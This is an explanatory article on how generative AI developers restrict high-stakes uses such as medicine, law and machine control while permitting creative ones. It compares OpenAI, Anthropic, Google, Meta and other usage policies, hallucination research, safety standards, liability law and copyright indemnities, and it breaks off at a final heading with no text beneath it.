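# Safety-critical and creative uses of generative AI: developers' restrictions and legal liability

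## Why the same model is treated differently for fiction and for medicine

Generative AI, best known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The companies that train the underlying models let people use them fairly freely for stories, pictures, jokes and games. For medicine, law or industrial control, they forbid some uses, allow others on conditions (often that a qualified person checks the result), and warn that any answer may be wrong. A statement that limits what people may use a model for or rely on it for is called a scope restriction. Understanding these restrictions requires knowing how the models go wrong.

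### How a model comes to write something false

A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by producing a likely continuation. Likely continuations are often true, because much of the training text is true, but nothing in that basic procedure checks whether they are. Researchers call the resulting fluent falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. An invented birthday does no harm in a short story, where any date will do, but a drug dose has a narrow correct range, and an invented one could harm a patient who takes it.

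Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model fits the statistical patterns of its training text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and invalid, on a test set that is half true statements and half random errors. Their result is a lower limit on how often the model writes errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

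Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the same model misclassifies when used to sort valid statements from wrong ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. δ, which is usually small after this stage, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model does hardly better than a coin toss when sorting dates for a birthday missing from the training text. Each right date also has 364 wrong alternatives, so the lower limit on errors is high. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to get at least 20% wrong.

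The paper contains no test of drug doses, but its reasoning suggests that a model is more likely to get a dose wrong if that dose rarely appears in print. A model would therefore be less reliable on the dose of a rarely prescribed drug for an infant with failing kidneys than on the adult dose of a common painkiller, which is printed often.

In the second stage, developers refine the model, partly to reduce such errors, and measure it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so models tuned for these scores end up guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

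Whether hallucination can be eliminated is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The paper also notes that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which gives developers some indication of when a model is uncertain. The proof doesn't give an error rate, which is what matters when a model is asked about a dose.

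### Safety-critical, high-stakes and creative use

A use is safety-critical if a wrong output can directly cause death, injury or serious physical damage, such as a dose calculation or a command to a valve in a chemical plant. High-stakes uses include these as well as decisions about a person's rights, money, job, housing or access to services, so ranking job applicants is high-stakes but not safety-critical. In a creative use, people want fiction, art, entertainment or a draft, and nobody relies on the output being correct.

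None of these definitions mentions subject matter. A crime novelist may ask a chatbot which poisonous berries a character could put in jam. A parent whose toddler has just eaten berries from a hedge may ask about the same plant in nearly the same words. If the chatbot wrongly describes a deadly berry as harmless, the novelist ends up with a botanical error, but the parent may decide not to call the poison line. The two cases differ in reliance (whether anyone acts on the answer as true) and consequence (what happens if it is false).

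Whether anyone relies on a text can also change after the model writes it. A doctor may ask for a draft of a letter to a patient, intending to correct it before sending it. If the doctor is busy and sends it unread, the patient relies on the uncorrected draft. This is awkward for developers, who see the request but seldom see what the person does with the answer.

*Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), defines the risk of a hazardous event as its frequency multiplied by its consequences (Risk = F × C). A model may be wrong about berries equally often in both conversations, so F is the same, but C is close to zero for the novelist.

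*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, meaning systems that act as well as answer. To get a safety score, the paper multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does, with each violation rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the result from 1. It leaves this score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. Another measure tracks whether an agent takes the same steps on every run, as flight software must. The paper allows users to drop this measure for open-ended creative work, since a writer who asks twice for an opening line would probably like two different ones. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only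 small improvements in reliability.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives 100 answers an hour about medicine doses and that one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. The system would then give a dangerous answer once every ten hours on average.

For comparison, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how much risk it has to remove. For functions that run continuously, SIL 1, the lowest, allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, as Lundteigen's table shows. SIL 4, the strictest, allows fewer than 10⁻⁸.

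| | Dangerous errors per hour | On average, one every | Multiple of the SIL 1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System without review | 0.1 | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| System with review that catches 95% of errors | 0.005 | 200 hours | 500 |
| Upper limit for SIL 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) | 1 |

A reviewer who catches 95% of errors still leaves the system at 500 times the limit. Meeting the limit through review alone would require a reviewer who misses no more than about one error in 10,000. Without review, the model could make no more than about one dangerous error in ten million answers. The gap also grows with traffic, and is a hundred times wider at 10,000 answers an hour than at 100.

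The inputs are assumptions, and measured values are hard to find. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for hallucination rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models, and reports that the accuracy of one older model, GPT-4o, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the test conditions changed. Figures that vary this much depend on the test as much as on the model, and they count falsehoods of every kind, most of which would hurt nobody. The 95% for review is also an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how much reviewers catch in practice.

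Here, too, the standard serves only as a point of comparison. IEC (2010), the second edition, exempts medical equipment that complies with a separate series, IEC 60601. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can measure how often it fails, whereas software fails systematically, with the same fault producing the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers therefore reach a SIL for software by applying increasingly rigorous development methods, without measuring a failure rate. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. An AI system's specification is implicit in its training data, nobody can review its workings line by line, and its behaviour is hard to predict. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the new edition's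 scope includes a clarification on AI, with the related requirements limited to hazard and risk analysis.

A model's dose calculation should be compared with that of the clinician who would otherwise have done it, and nobody certifies clinicians to a safety integrity level (SIL). This comparison may favour the model in some settings. But hospitals know a good deal about how clinicians err and have built their double-checks around those errors.

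### Who stands between the model and the injury

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a tool that suggests doses, a nurse at a clinic consults the tool, and a patient receives ten times the right dose. The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm and the clinic are both deployers, which are businesses or public bodies that build a model into a product or service or use it in their work. The nurse is the user, and the patient is the injured third party.

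The chain is often shorter. When someone asks a developer's own chatbot about a rash, the developer is also the deployer, and the user is the person at risk. The chain can also be longer, with several firms between the model and the clinic.

Each link in this chain has its own contract, which as a rule binds only the parties to it. The developer can make the software firm promise not to offer medical advice without a professional's review, and can stop supplying the model or sue if the firm breaks that promise. The patient has promised nothing to anyone, so although the developer's terms may settle who pays whom among the companies, they do not by themselves take away the patient's claim.

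A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Sellers make some warranties in words, and the law implies others. For instance, when a seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, the law implies a warranty that the goods are fit for that purpose. American law lets sellers disclaim many implied warranties, while European law gives them much less room to do so with consumers.

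An injured person who has no contract can turn to injury law, known as tort. To prove negligence, or a failure to take reasonable care, the patient would have to show that the developer, the software firm or the clinic owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the overdose. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injury even if it was careful. The dispute is then about whether the product was defective and whether software counts as a product at all.

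Under the usual American scheme, a product may be defective because of how the individual item was made, how it was designed, or missing or inadequate warnings. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Scope restrictions matter under both approaches, because a warning against medical use is relevant to what people could expect. The warning may also count against the developer as evidence that it foresaw the danger.

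### Restrictions before ChatGPT

Software companies were singling out safety-critical uses in their licences more than two decades before ChatGPT. *Java's capabilities* (Hermann, 1998), an online forum post, quotes a passage from the licence for Sun Microsystems' Java development kit. Sun stated that the software was not designed or intended for the on-line control of aircraft or air traffic, or for building or running a nuclear facility, and licensees had to warrant that they would not use it for these purposes. In another licence, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB, Sun named only nuclear facilities and disclaimed any warranty of fitness for such use.

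After Oracle bought Sun, Oracle's lawyers instead made customers who use the software in dangerous applications responsible for all the fail-safes and backups, in a clause that ManualsLib reproduces. The wording spread well beyond Java. Law Insider, a contract database, lists one standard "High Risk Activities" clause in 27 contracts. That clause covers settings where a failure could lead directly to death, injury or severe physical or environmental damage, which nearly matches the definition of safety-critical use above.

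The clauses did not settle whether Java was good enough for systems whose failure might kill people. Kwon, Wellings and King, at the University of York, drew up 23 criteria for judging that.

Machine learning researchers took the same idea from warning labels on food and toys. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a page or two of documentation with each model, including a field for "out-of-scope uses". The examples were technical and rather mild, such as a caution against using a text model on passages shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers expected the cards' readers to include firms building products on a model and people affected by its outputs, who might use the information to "pursue remedies".

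OpenAI's card for GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, warned that such models do not distinguish fact from fiction. In a passage quoted by Hugging Face, OpenAI said it did not support uses that "require the generated text to be true". A copy of the card in AlphaNeural's *gpt2 xl* lists games, chatbots and "amusing generations" among the model's uses.

BigScience, the research collaboration behind the 2022 language model BLOOM, restricted uses according to their consequences. BLOOM's model card, visible in the edit history under Hugging Face's *Adding blurb about mistaking sentience*, put high-stakes settings out of scope, along with any use that materially affects a person's livelihood or wellbeing. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the card's prohibited uses also informed the restrictions in BLOOM's licence, turning advice to readers into conditions of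 use.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 brought the distinction to a mass audience. Within days, Soumith Chintala, co-creator of the machine learning software PyTorch, said it was really good for creative work but that he was unlikely to trust it with automation, where predictability matters, according to Axios' *New AI chatbot is scary good* (2022). In December tweets quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important yet: "fun creative inspiration; great! reliance for factual queries; not such a good idea."

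## How developers write restrictions on high-stakes use

Developers put most of their restrictions on use in a usage policy, which is part of the customer's contract and lists uses that are forbidden or allowed only under certain conditions. People who sign up for ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while companies that build on OpenAI's models accept separate business terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products and prevail if the documents conflict. Both groups must follow the same usage policy.

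Two leading developers rewrote their policies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs its Claude models, took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November.

### Bans, conditions, disclaimers and exceptions

Developers prohibit some uses whatever precautions the customer takes. Anthropic, for example, prohibits anyone from using Claude, even with human review, to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement or criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or how long to imprison someone.

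Developers set conditions on most high-stakes uses rather than banning them. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The rule appears in a list of prohibitions, but in effect it allows this automation if a person reviews the results. A bank, for example, may have a model process loan applications under that condition.

A disclaimer does not prohibit any use, so someone who ignores it has broken no rule and the developer has no breach to punish. In its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), Anthropic reminded customers that models can produce false information and asked them to "independently verify our model responses". The nearest equivalent in the 2026 text is a remark that the products "may not be suitable for all use cases". Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant have included the phrase "entertainment purposes".

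OpenAI also grants "case-by-case exceptions" to partners whose plans it considers beneficial. It looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and each exception covers only the approved use. The policy doesn't provide for a public list of exceptions, so outsiders reading a ban can't tell who is exempt. Anthropic can make similar exceptions in contracts with "certain governmental customers". It also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that loosen automatic blocking for approved customers.

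### OpenAI's advice rule now addresses the builder

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, barred customers from using ChatGPT and its other products for the "provision of tailored advice" in fields where advisers need a licence, including law and medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The wording could cover advice given by the customer or by ChatGPT. If a man described his chest pain to ChatGPT and it told him what to do, he had arguably used it to obtain tailored medical advice with no doctor involved. Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* took the rule to mean that individuals could not use the products to provide any legal or medical advice.

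The 2026 text forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a professional's involvement. The rule does not apply to the man with chest pain, who has built nothing and is advising nobody else, but it does apply to a start-up that sells a chatbot for people with chest pain. A new prohibition also bars the start-up from stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

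The narrower wording also no longer covers some people who are not patients. Suppose a woman with no legal training uses ChatGPT to advise her neighbour about an eviction. The 2025 wording covered her, but the 2026 advice rule does not, because she has not built or offered an AI tool. She could still break OpenAI's general ban on illicit activities if the law where she lives allows only lawyers to give such advice.

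The policy binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself, so ChatGPT can answer the man's question without a doctor, while a start-up selling the same answers from the same model must involve one. It is unclear how much the doctor must do, because OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". It might mean checking every answer, or writing the chatbot's instructions and reading a sample of its conversations.

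OpenAI also changed its rule on automation from covering "high-stakes decisions" in 2025 to "high-stakes actions" in 2026, which include transactions, submissions and other steps as well as decisions. The new wording suits AI agents. An agent that files a tenant's reply in an eviction case may not have decided anything, since the tenant had already chosen to contest the eviction, but she could lose her home if it files the wrong form. Under the new wording, someone has to review the filing.

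The sensitive areas are nearly the same as before and include critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, law, medicine, migration and the safety components of products. The list now begins with "in areas such as", so OpenAI can apply the rule to areas it has not named. The test is whether a step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests".

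OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes to high-stakes uses as clarifications and does not mention the advice rule separately. But the new wording also changes the scope of the rules, since the advice rule now covers fewer people and the automation rule covers more acts.

### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI once checked what developers were building before they could launch. The changelog at the end of its policy begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for individual types of use, and by November the policy listed uses that OpenAI almost always approved. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised the policy around "App Review".

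OpenAI then gave up advance approval in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, provided they followed the rules. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register at all. It would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later.

Under the old system, OpenAI could refuse a dosing tool before any patient used it. Under monitoring, it has to infer an application's purpose from its requests, which may reveal as little as the two questions about poisonous berries. However, a company can review its customers' applications by hand when it has a few hundred customers, but not when it has millions.

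The later entries mostly record OpenAI combining its rules. In February 2023 it merged its rules on content with its rules on types of use, and added guidance for industries it considered high-risk. In October 2025 it adopted one set of rules for all its products.

The 2026 revision restores some requirements for advance approval. National security and intelligence uses already needed approval, and law enforcement uses and services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need it too. A business does not need approval just for building a model into its own application, so a hospital can launch a dosing tool without showing it to OpenAI first.

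### Anthropic's conditions for advice and decisions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* separates bans that apply to everyone from conditions for high-risk uses. Some of these conditions apply to what it calls high-risk AI recommendations in eleven areas.

| Area | Examples of what the conditions cover |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition; changing a treatment or dose; interpreting test results |
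| Finance | Recommending particular investments; preparing someone's tax return |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan; setting its rate |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applicants; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening candidates; setting shifts or pay; dismissing a worker |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students; grading an exam that determines graduation |
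| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; ending a care programme |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who gets a benefit and how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case; determining asylum status |

People mostly receive legal, medical and financial recommendations as advice, while in the other eight areas someone else uses the recommendation to make a decision about them. In both cases, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation beforehand and have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. That person remains responsible for the result.

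Anthropic's wording is much more specific than OpenAI's "appropriate involvement", although "meaningfully" is still open to interpretation. Anthropic sets no minimum review time, so a recruiter with the right training and full authority to change rankings could still approve 300 an hour, spending 12 seconds on each.

The business must also tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped produce it. It does not have to name Anthropic or Claude. Separately, any chatbot that talks to outside users must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface.

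These conditions do not apply to general information, such as how a disease works or what a law says, or to wellness content about sleep or exercise. They also do not apply when Claude explains a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, helps with internal drafts and research, carries out a decision that a person has made, or applies a fixed formula that leaves it no judgment about the individual.

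The conditions also don't apply to business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual, even when the work has large effects. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* reports that the consultancy Deloitte repeatedly used AI in large projects that turned out to contain invented references.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes reports that may have had many readers. But Anthropic's conditions do not require a qualified reviewer for a report that concerns no particular person, even if a government bases a programme on it.

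Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person, where the law permits. An insurer may let Claude pay a claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered. A public body may let it grant or continue a benefit, and a health service may let it accept someone into a programme. The insurer can pay a patient's $1,000 claim in full without review, but someone must check a payment of $900 on the same claim, because a reduced amount is not wholly favourable.

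This is presumably because wrongly approving coverage costs the insurer money, while wrongly denying it may leave a patient without treatment. The list does not include loans, jobs or flats. A loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it, and offering a flat to one applicant means refusing the others.

### Anthropic's conditions for machines

Other conditions apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval. They cover six kinds of physical action:

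- moving a vehicle, drone or robot where people may be present
- applying force that could injure someone
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body, for instance by giving a drug
- controlling safety systems such as fire suppression
- running industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person steps in or the connection to Anthropic's service drops, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment itself or a controller "independent of model output" must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and the like.

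Independent limits help because engineers can test a simple limiter far more thoroughly than a language model. Suppose a model sends a dangerously fast command once every ten hours, and the limiter fails to block one such command in 1,000. A dangerous movement would then occur about once every 10,000 hours, as long as the limiter's failures are independent of the model's. But a limiter only blocks commands that are out of bounds. If a limiter allows doses of up to 20 units, it will let through 15 units for a patient who needs 5.

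The conditions do not apply to household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort. They also do not apply to equipment that Claude only monitors, laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, or code and movement paths that a qualified person reviews before the machine runs them.

The rules are less clear on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's general ban covers attacks, such as disrupting a power grid or a water treatment plant. A broader reminder beside the six physical actions describes actions "related to" critical infrastructure as prohibited. A water company that wants Claude to set its pump speeds could read this as a ban, or treat the pumps as an industrial process and follow the conditions.

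In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, Cornelißen (2026) identifies the machine rule as new and warns that customers and in-house lawyers can now hold a team to whatever the policy spells out. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, so a company can't excuse a breach by saying the agent acted on its own.

### How Anthropic's conditions changed

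In 2023 Anthropic banned businesses from using Claude to make automated decisions about people's credit, jobs and housing. It required professional review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 6 June 2024, replaced the bans with conditions, so a business could use Claude in hiring or loan approvals if a qualified professional reviewed the decision. The 2023 policy may already have allowed this, since a decision that a professional reviews is not fully automated.

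The 2024 conditions covered content for consumers or the public and decisions about an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, described them as applying only to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This was hard to apply to hiring, because software that ranks job applicants shows the ranking to recruiters, not to the applicants. A software firm could conclude that the conditions did not apply, even though the update gave employment as an example of a high-risk use.

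The 2026 text makes clear that anyone who uses Claude to screen, rank or reject candidates needs a qualified reviewer and must tell the candidates about the AI. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic considers the review and disclosure duties unchanged. But in practice they are new for a firm that had relied on the August 2025 notice.

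The revision also loosened one condition. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that automatically published news and media content is no longer on the high-risk list, so it does not need review on that ground. Rijo also notes that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and may now act if it suspects one.

### A clinic's chatbot that adjusts a dose

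Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for people with diabetes. A patient types in her morning blood sugar, and the chatbot tells her to raise her insulin from 10 units to 12.

OpenAI's policy requires a licensed professional to be appropriately involved because the clinic is offering others an AI tool that gives tailored medical advice. A doctor who set up the chatbot and reads its logs every Friday might be enough. If the chatbot also changes the prescription in the clinic's records, it is automating a high-stakes action, and OpenAI requires human review. The policy does not set a time for that review, but reading the logs on Friday would be too late to stop a patient from injecting the wrong dose on Monday.

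Anthropic's policy names dose changes. A qualified person must review the 12-unit recommendation before the patient sees it, so the Friday check doesn't comply. The clinic might avoid the review requirement by having a doctor write a fixed table of blood sugar readings and doses, and having Claude only look up the right row. The exclusion for fixed formulas would then seem to apply. Claude could still misread 110 as 170 and pick the wrong row, a mistake a reviewer might have caught.

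If Claude controls an insulin pump directly, Anthropic's rules for machines apply. The pump must enforce its own maximum dose, and a qualified person must be able to stop it. Cutting off insulin can be dangerous, so a sensible safe state would be a background rate that a clinician has set in advance. It is unclear whether someone must also approve each change, because a dose adjustment is a medical recommendation, which needs prior review, but Anthropic wrote the machine rules for hardware that acts without approval.

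### A robot arm near workers

OpenAI has no rule that mentions robots, but its automation rule covers actions that materially affect a person's safety. The rule appears to apply when a model controls a warehouse robot arm beside people packing boxes, because the arm could break someone's wrist. The rule's list of sensitive areas is only illustrative, so it could apply even if packing boxes is not on the list.

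If the rule applies, the warehouse needs human review. The arm makes several movements a second, too many for a person to approve each one. A supervisor could review the task before the arm starts, or watch it and intervene, but it is unclear from the policy whether either is enough.

Anthropic's rules fit this case much better. The arm can exert enough force to injure someone, so the warehouse needs a qualified person who can stop it, a safe response to a lost connection, and limits on speed, force and reach that Claude can't override. For example, if Claude orders the arm to move at 2 metres a second and the controller allows only 0.25, the controller limits it to 0.25.

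These conditions would not apply to the warehouse if Claude wrote the arm's path in advance and an engineer checked it before the arm moved. The engineer's review would then be the main protection against a bad path, and Anthropic's policy would no longer require the independent limits. Machinery and workplace safety law might still require them.

### A patient asking about her own test result

A woman sees a high potassium reading on her hospital's website before her doctor has called. She asks a chatbot whether she should stop taking her blood pressure tablets.

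OpenAI's 2026 policy allows the user's question because she is not building a tool for others and nothing happens automatically. It is doubtful whether the 2025 wording allowed it.

Anthropic's policy is harder to apply. It classifies interpreting someone's test results to advise on treatment as a high-risk recommendation, and its conditions apply to "anyone" who uses Claude to make one. Taken literally, the policy would require the woman to find a clinician to review Claude's answer before she read it. The conditions make more sense if they apply only to people who deliver advice to someone else, and the policy's wording about advice "delivered" to an individual supports that reading.

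One exclusion would allow Claude to help her understand her doctor's explanation of the result, if she had one. Another allows it to describe in general how potassium affects the heart. But she has only a number and is asking about her own tablets, so neither exclusion covers what she most wants to know.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were clearer about who had to meet the conditions. In 2023 the conditions appeared under a heading for businesses, and in 2024 they applied to "integrations" and referred to "your business". Anthropic has since broadened its wording to cover anyone, while OpenAI has narrowed its advice rule to builders.

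### Other developers' terms

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Because the rule covers only harmful decisions, a bank could approve loans automatically, which Anthropic does not allow. "Supervision" is also a weaker requirement than "review", since someone who watches overall results without checking individual cases might satisfy it.

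Google has separate rules for the health models it offers to developers. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health. OpenAI similarly forbids customers from claiming that an AI holds credentials.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI bars "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being. The clause does not mention human review, although the word "automated" suggests that a person may still use the model's output when deciding. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same clause in consumer terms dated 12 October 2026.

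Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The table gives the terms attached to one release from each company. The companies' hosted services have separate terms.

| Developer | Terms | Restriction on high-stakes use | Role for a human |
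|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Prohibited use policy for generative AI | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk areas | Supervision makes the use acceptable |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Acceptable use policy | No high-stakes automated decisions about people | None stated |
| Meta | Acceptable use policy for Llama 4, April 2025 | No unlicensed professional practice; no operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery | A licensed professional may practise; no exception for supervised machinery |
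| Mistral | Apache 2.0 licence for Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None | None |
| DeepSeek | MIT licence for DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None | None |

### What a licence can do after download

Meta's ban on operating heavy machinery is stricter than Anthropic's conditions for the robot arm, but much harder to enforce. Anthropic can suspend the warehouse's account, but if the warehouse runs Llama on its own computers, Meta can't see the commands or switch the model off, and it will probably never learn about the arm unless someone gets hurt.

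Meta would then have to rely on the courts. A licence gives permission to copy and use something on certain terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model-railway software, a US appeals court held that the terms of a free licence can be conditions of that permission. Someone who breaks such a condition may be infringing copyright, and the owner can ask a court to stop them.

It is uncertain whether developers can use copyright to enforce these restrictions on model weights. American copyright law protects what human authors create, and an automatic training process produces the weights. If copyright does not protect them, the developer can still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who agreed to the terms. BLOOM's licence therefore requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. If someone leaves them out, the next recipient may not have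 agreed to any terms.

These restrictions probably work best on organisations that would have been careful anyway. A hospital's lawyers are likely to read the licence before the hospital installs the model. A developer can also ask websites to take down copies that break the terms, though this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Some developers don't restrict use at all. DeepSeek's licence for its 2023 models barred military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. For R1, the company switched to the MIT licence, which permits any use and disclaims all warranties. A clinic that uses R1 to adjust insulin doses with no doctor involved does not breach that licence, although it may well break the law.

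## How creative and entertainment uses are permitted and what risks they carry

Developers let people write fiction, satire and role-play with their models without a qualified reviewer, but they prohibit some content in every setting.

### What a fictional setting permits

OpenAI's public Model Spec explains how its models should handle fiction. The 2025 versions allowed models to write erotica or extreme gore where a creative context made it appropriate, but never sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited sexually explicit content generally, with no exception for novels.

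Rules on depicting real people depend partly on whether the audience might be fooled. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits deceptive impersonation without explicit disclosure, so a comedian can publish a fake speech by a prime minister if she labels it as parody. OpenAI's October 2025 policy required consent for using a person's likeness in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Microsoft's (2025) terms for its consumer Copilot assistant go further and forbid images, voice or video of other people without their permission. They make no exception for parody, so the comedian would need the prime minister's permission even if she labelled the speech.

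Labelling content as fake or fictional helps when the harm comes from deception, but it doesn't help a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. Similarly, someone could still use a working recipe for a nerve agent if a character in a thriller reads it aloud.

Some bans are broader than developers probably intend. Microsoft's consumer terms forbid using Copilot to create "violence or gore", again with no exception for fiction. Taken literally, that rules out most crime novels. Yet in a transparency note of 18 August, Microsoft (2026) lists stories, poems and song lyrics among Copilot's intended uses, and says Copilot will write them "in most cases" but may refuse if a request contains certain words. A novelist will therefore learn more about the limits by seeing what Copilot refuses than by reading the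 consumer terms.

### Who pays if the output infringes copyright

A model trained on copyrighted books and pictures sometimes produces something close to one of them. If a publisher prints a generated picture that resembles an illustrator's work, the illustrator may sue for copyright infringement. Developers have taken on part of this risk through indemnities, which are promises to pay claims that others bring against a customer. Microsoft announced one in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed within about four months.

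The table gives the main terms as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main conditions | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Business customers of its commercial Copilot products and Azure OpenAI | Keep the filters on; have the right to use the input; add required safeguards when building on Azure | Trademark claims over commercial use; uses the customer should know are likely to infringe |
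| Google | Business customers of listed Cloud and Workspace services | Keep filters and source citations on; stop using the output after notice of a claim | Trademark claims over commercial use; deliberate infringement |
| OpenAI | Business customers of its API (the interface for building on its models) and ChatGPT Enterprise | Use the filters and safety features; have the right to use the input | Trademark claims over commercial use; output that the customer has modified or combined with other products |
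| Anthropic | Paying business customers | Use the service as the terms allow | Trademark claims over commercial use; patented inventions in the output; claims arising from the customer's changes or input |

Suppose a cereal company uses generative AI to create a cartoon fox for its boxes. If an illustrator says the fox copies his drawing, the AI developer may have to defend the company against the copyright claim and pay any damages. If a rival says shoppers will mistake the fox for the rival's mascot, that is a trademark claim, and the developer doesn't have to defend the company or pay.

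The exclusions for modified output matter especially in creative work, because designers usually crop a generated picture, repaint parts of it or combine it with other material in a layout. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from such changes, so a designer who repaints a fox's tail would probably still be covered if the dispute is about its face. OpenAI's broader exclusion applies where a customer has modified or transformed the output, which could leave much ordinary design work uncovered.

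Microsoft has since changed its terms. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing it, and that in August it revised its wording on copyright protection for AI output. A business relying on the promise therefore needs to check the terms for the specific product and month.

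People using the consumer version of Copilot get no such promise. Under the consumer terms, they instead agree to cover Microsoft's losses, including its lawyers' fees, if someone sues it over a picture they made with Copilot. Microsoft also declines to promise that responses won't infringe copyright or defame anyone. It limits the service to personal use and warns that other people may receive the same creation.

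### No similar promise about accuracy

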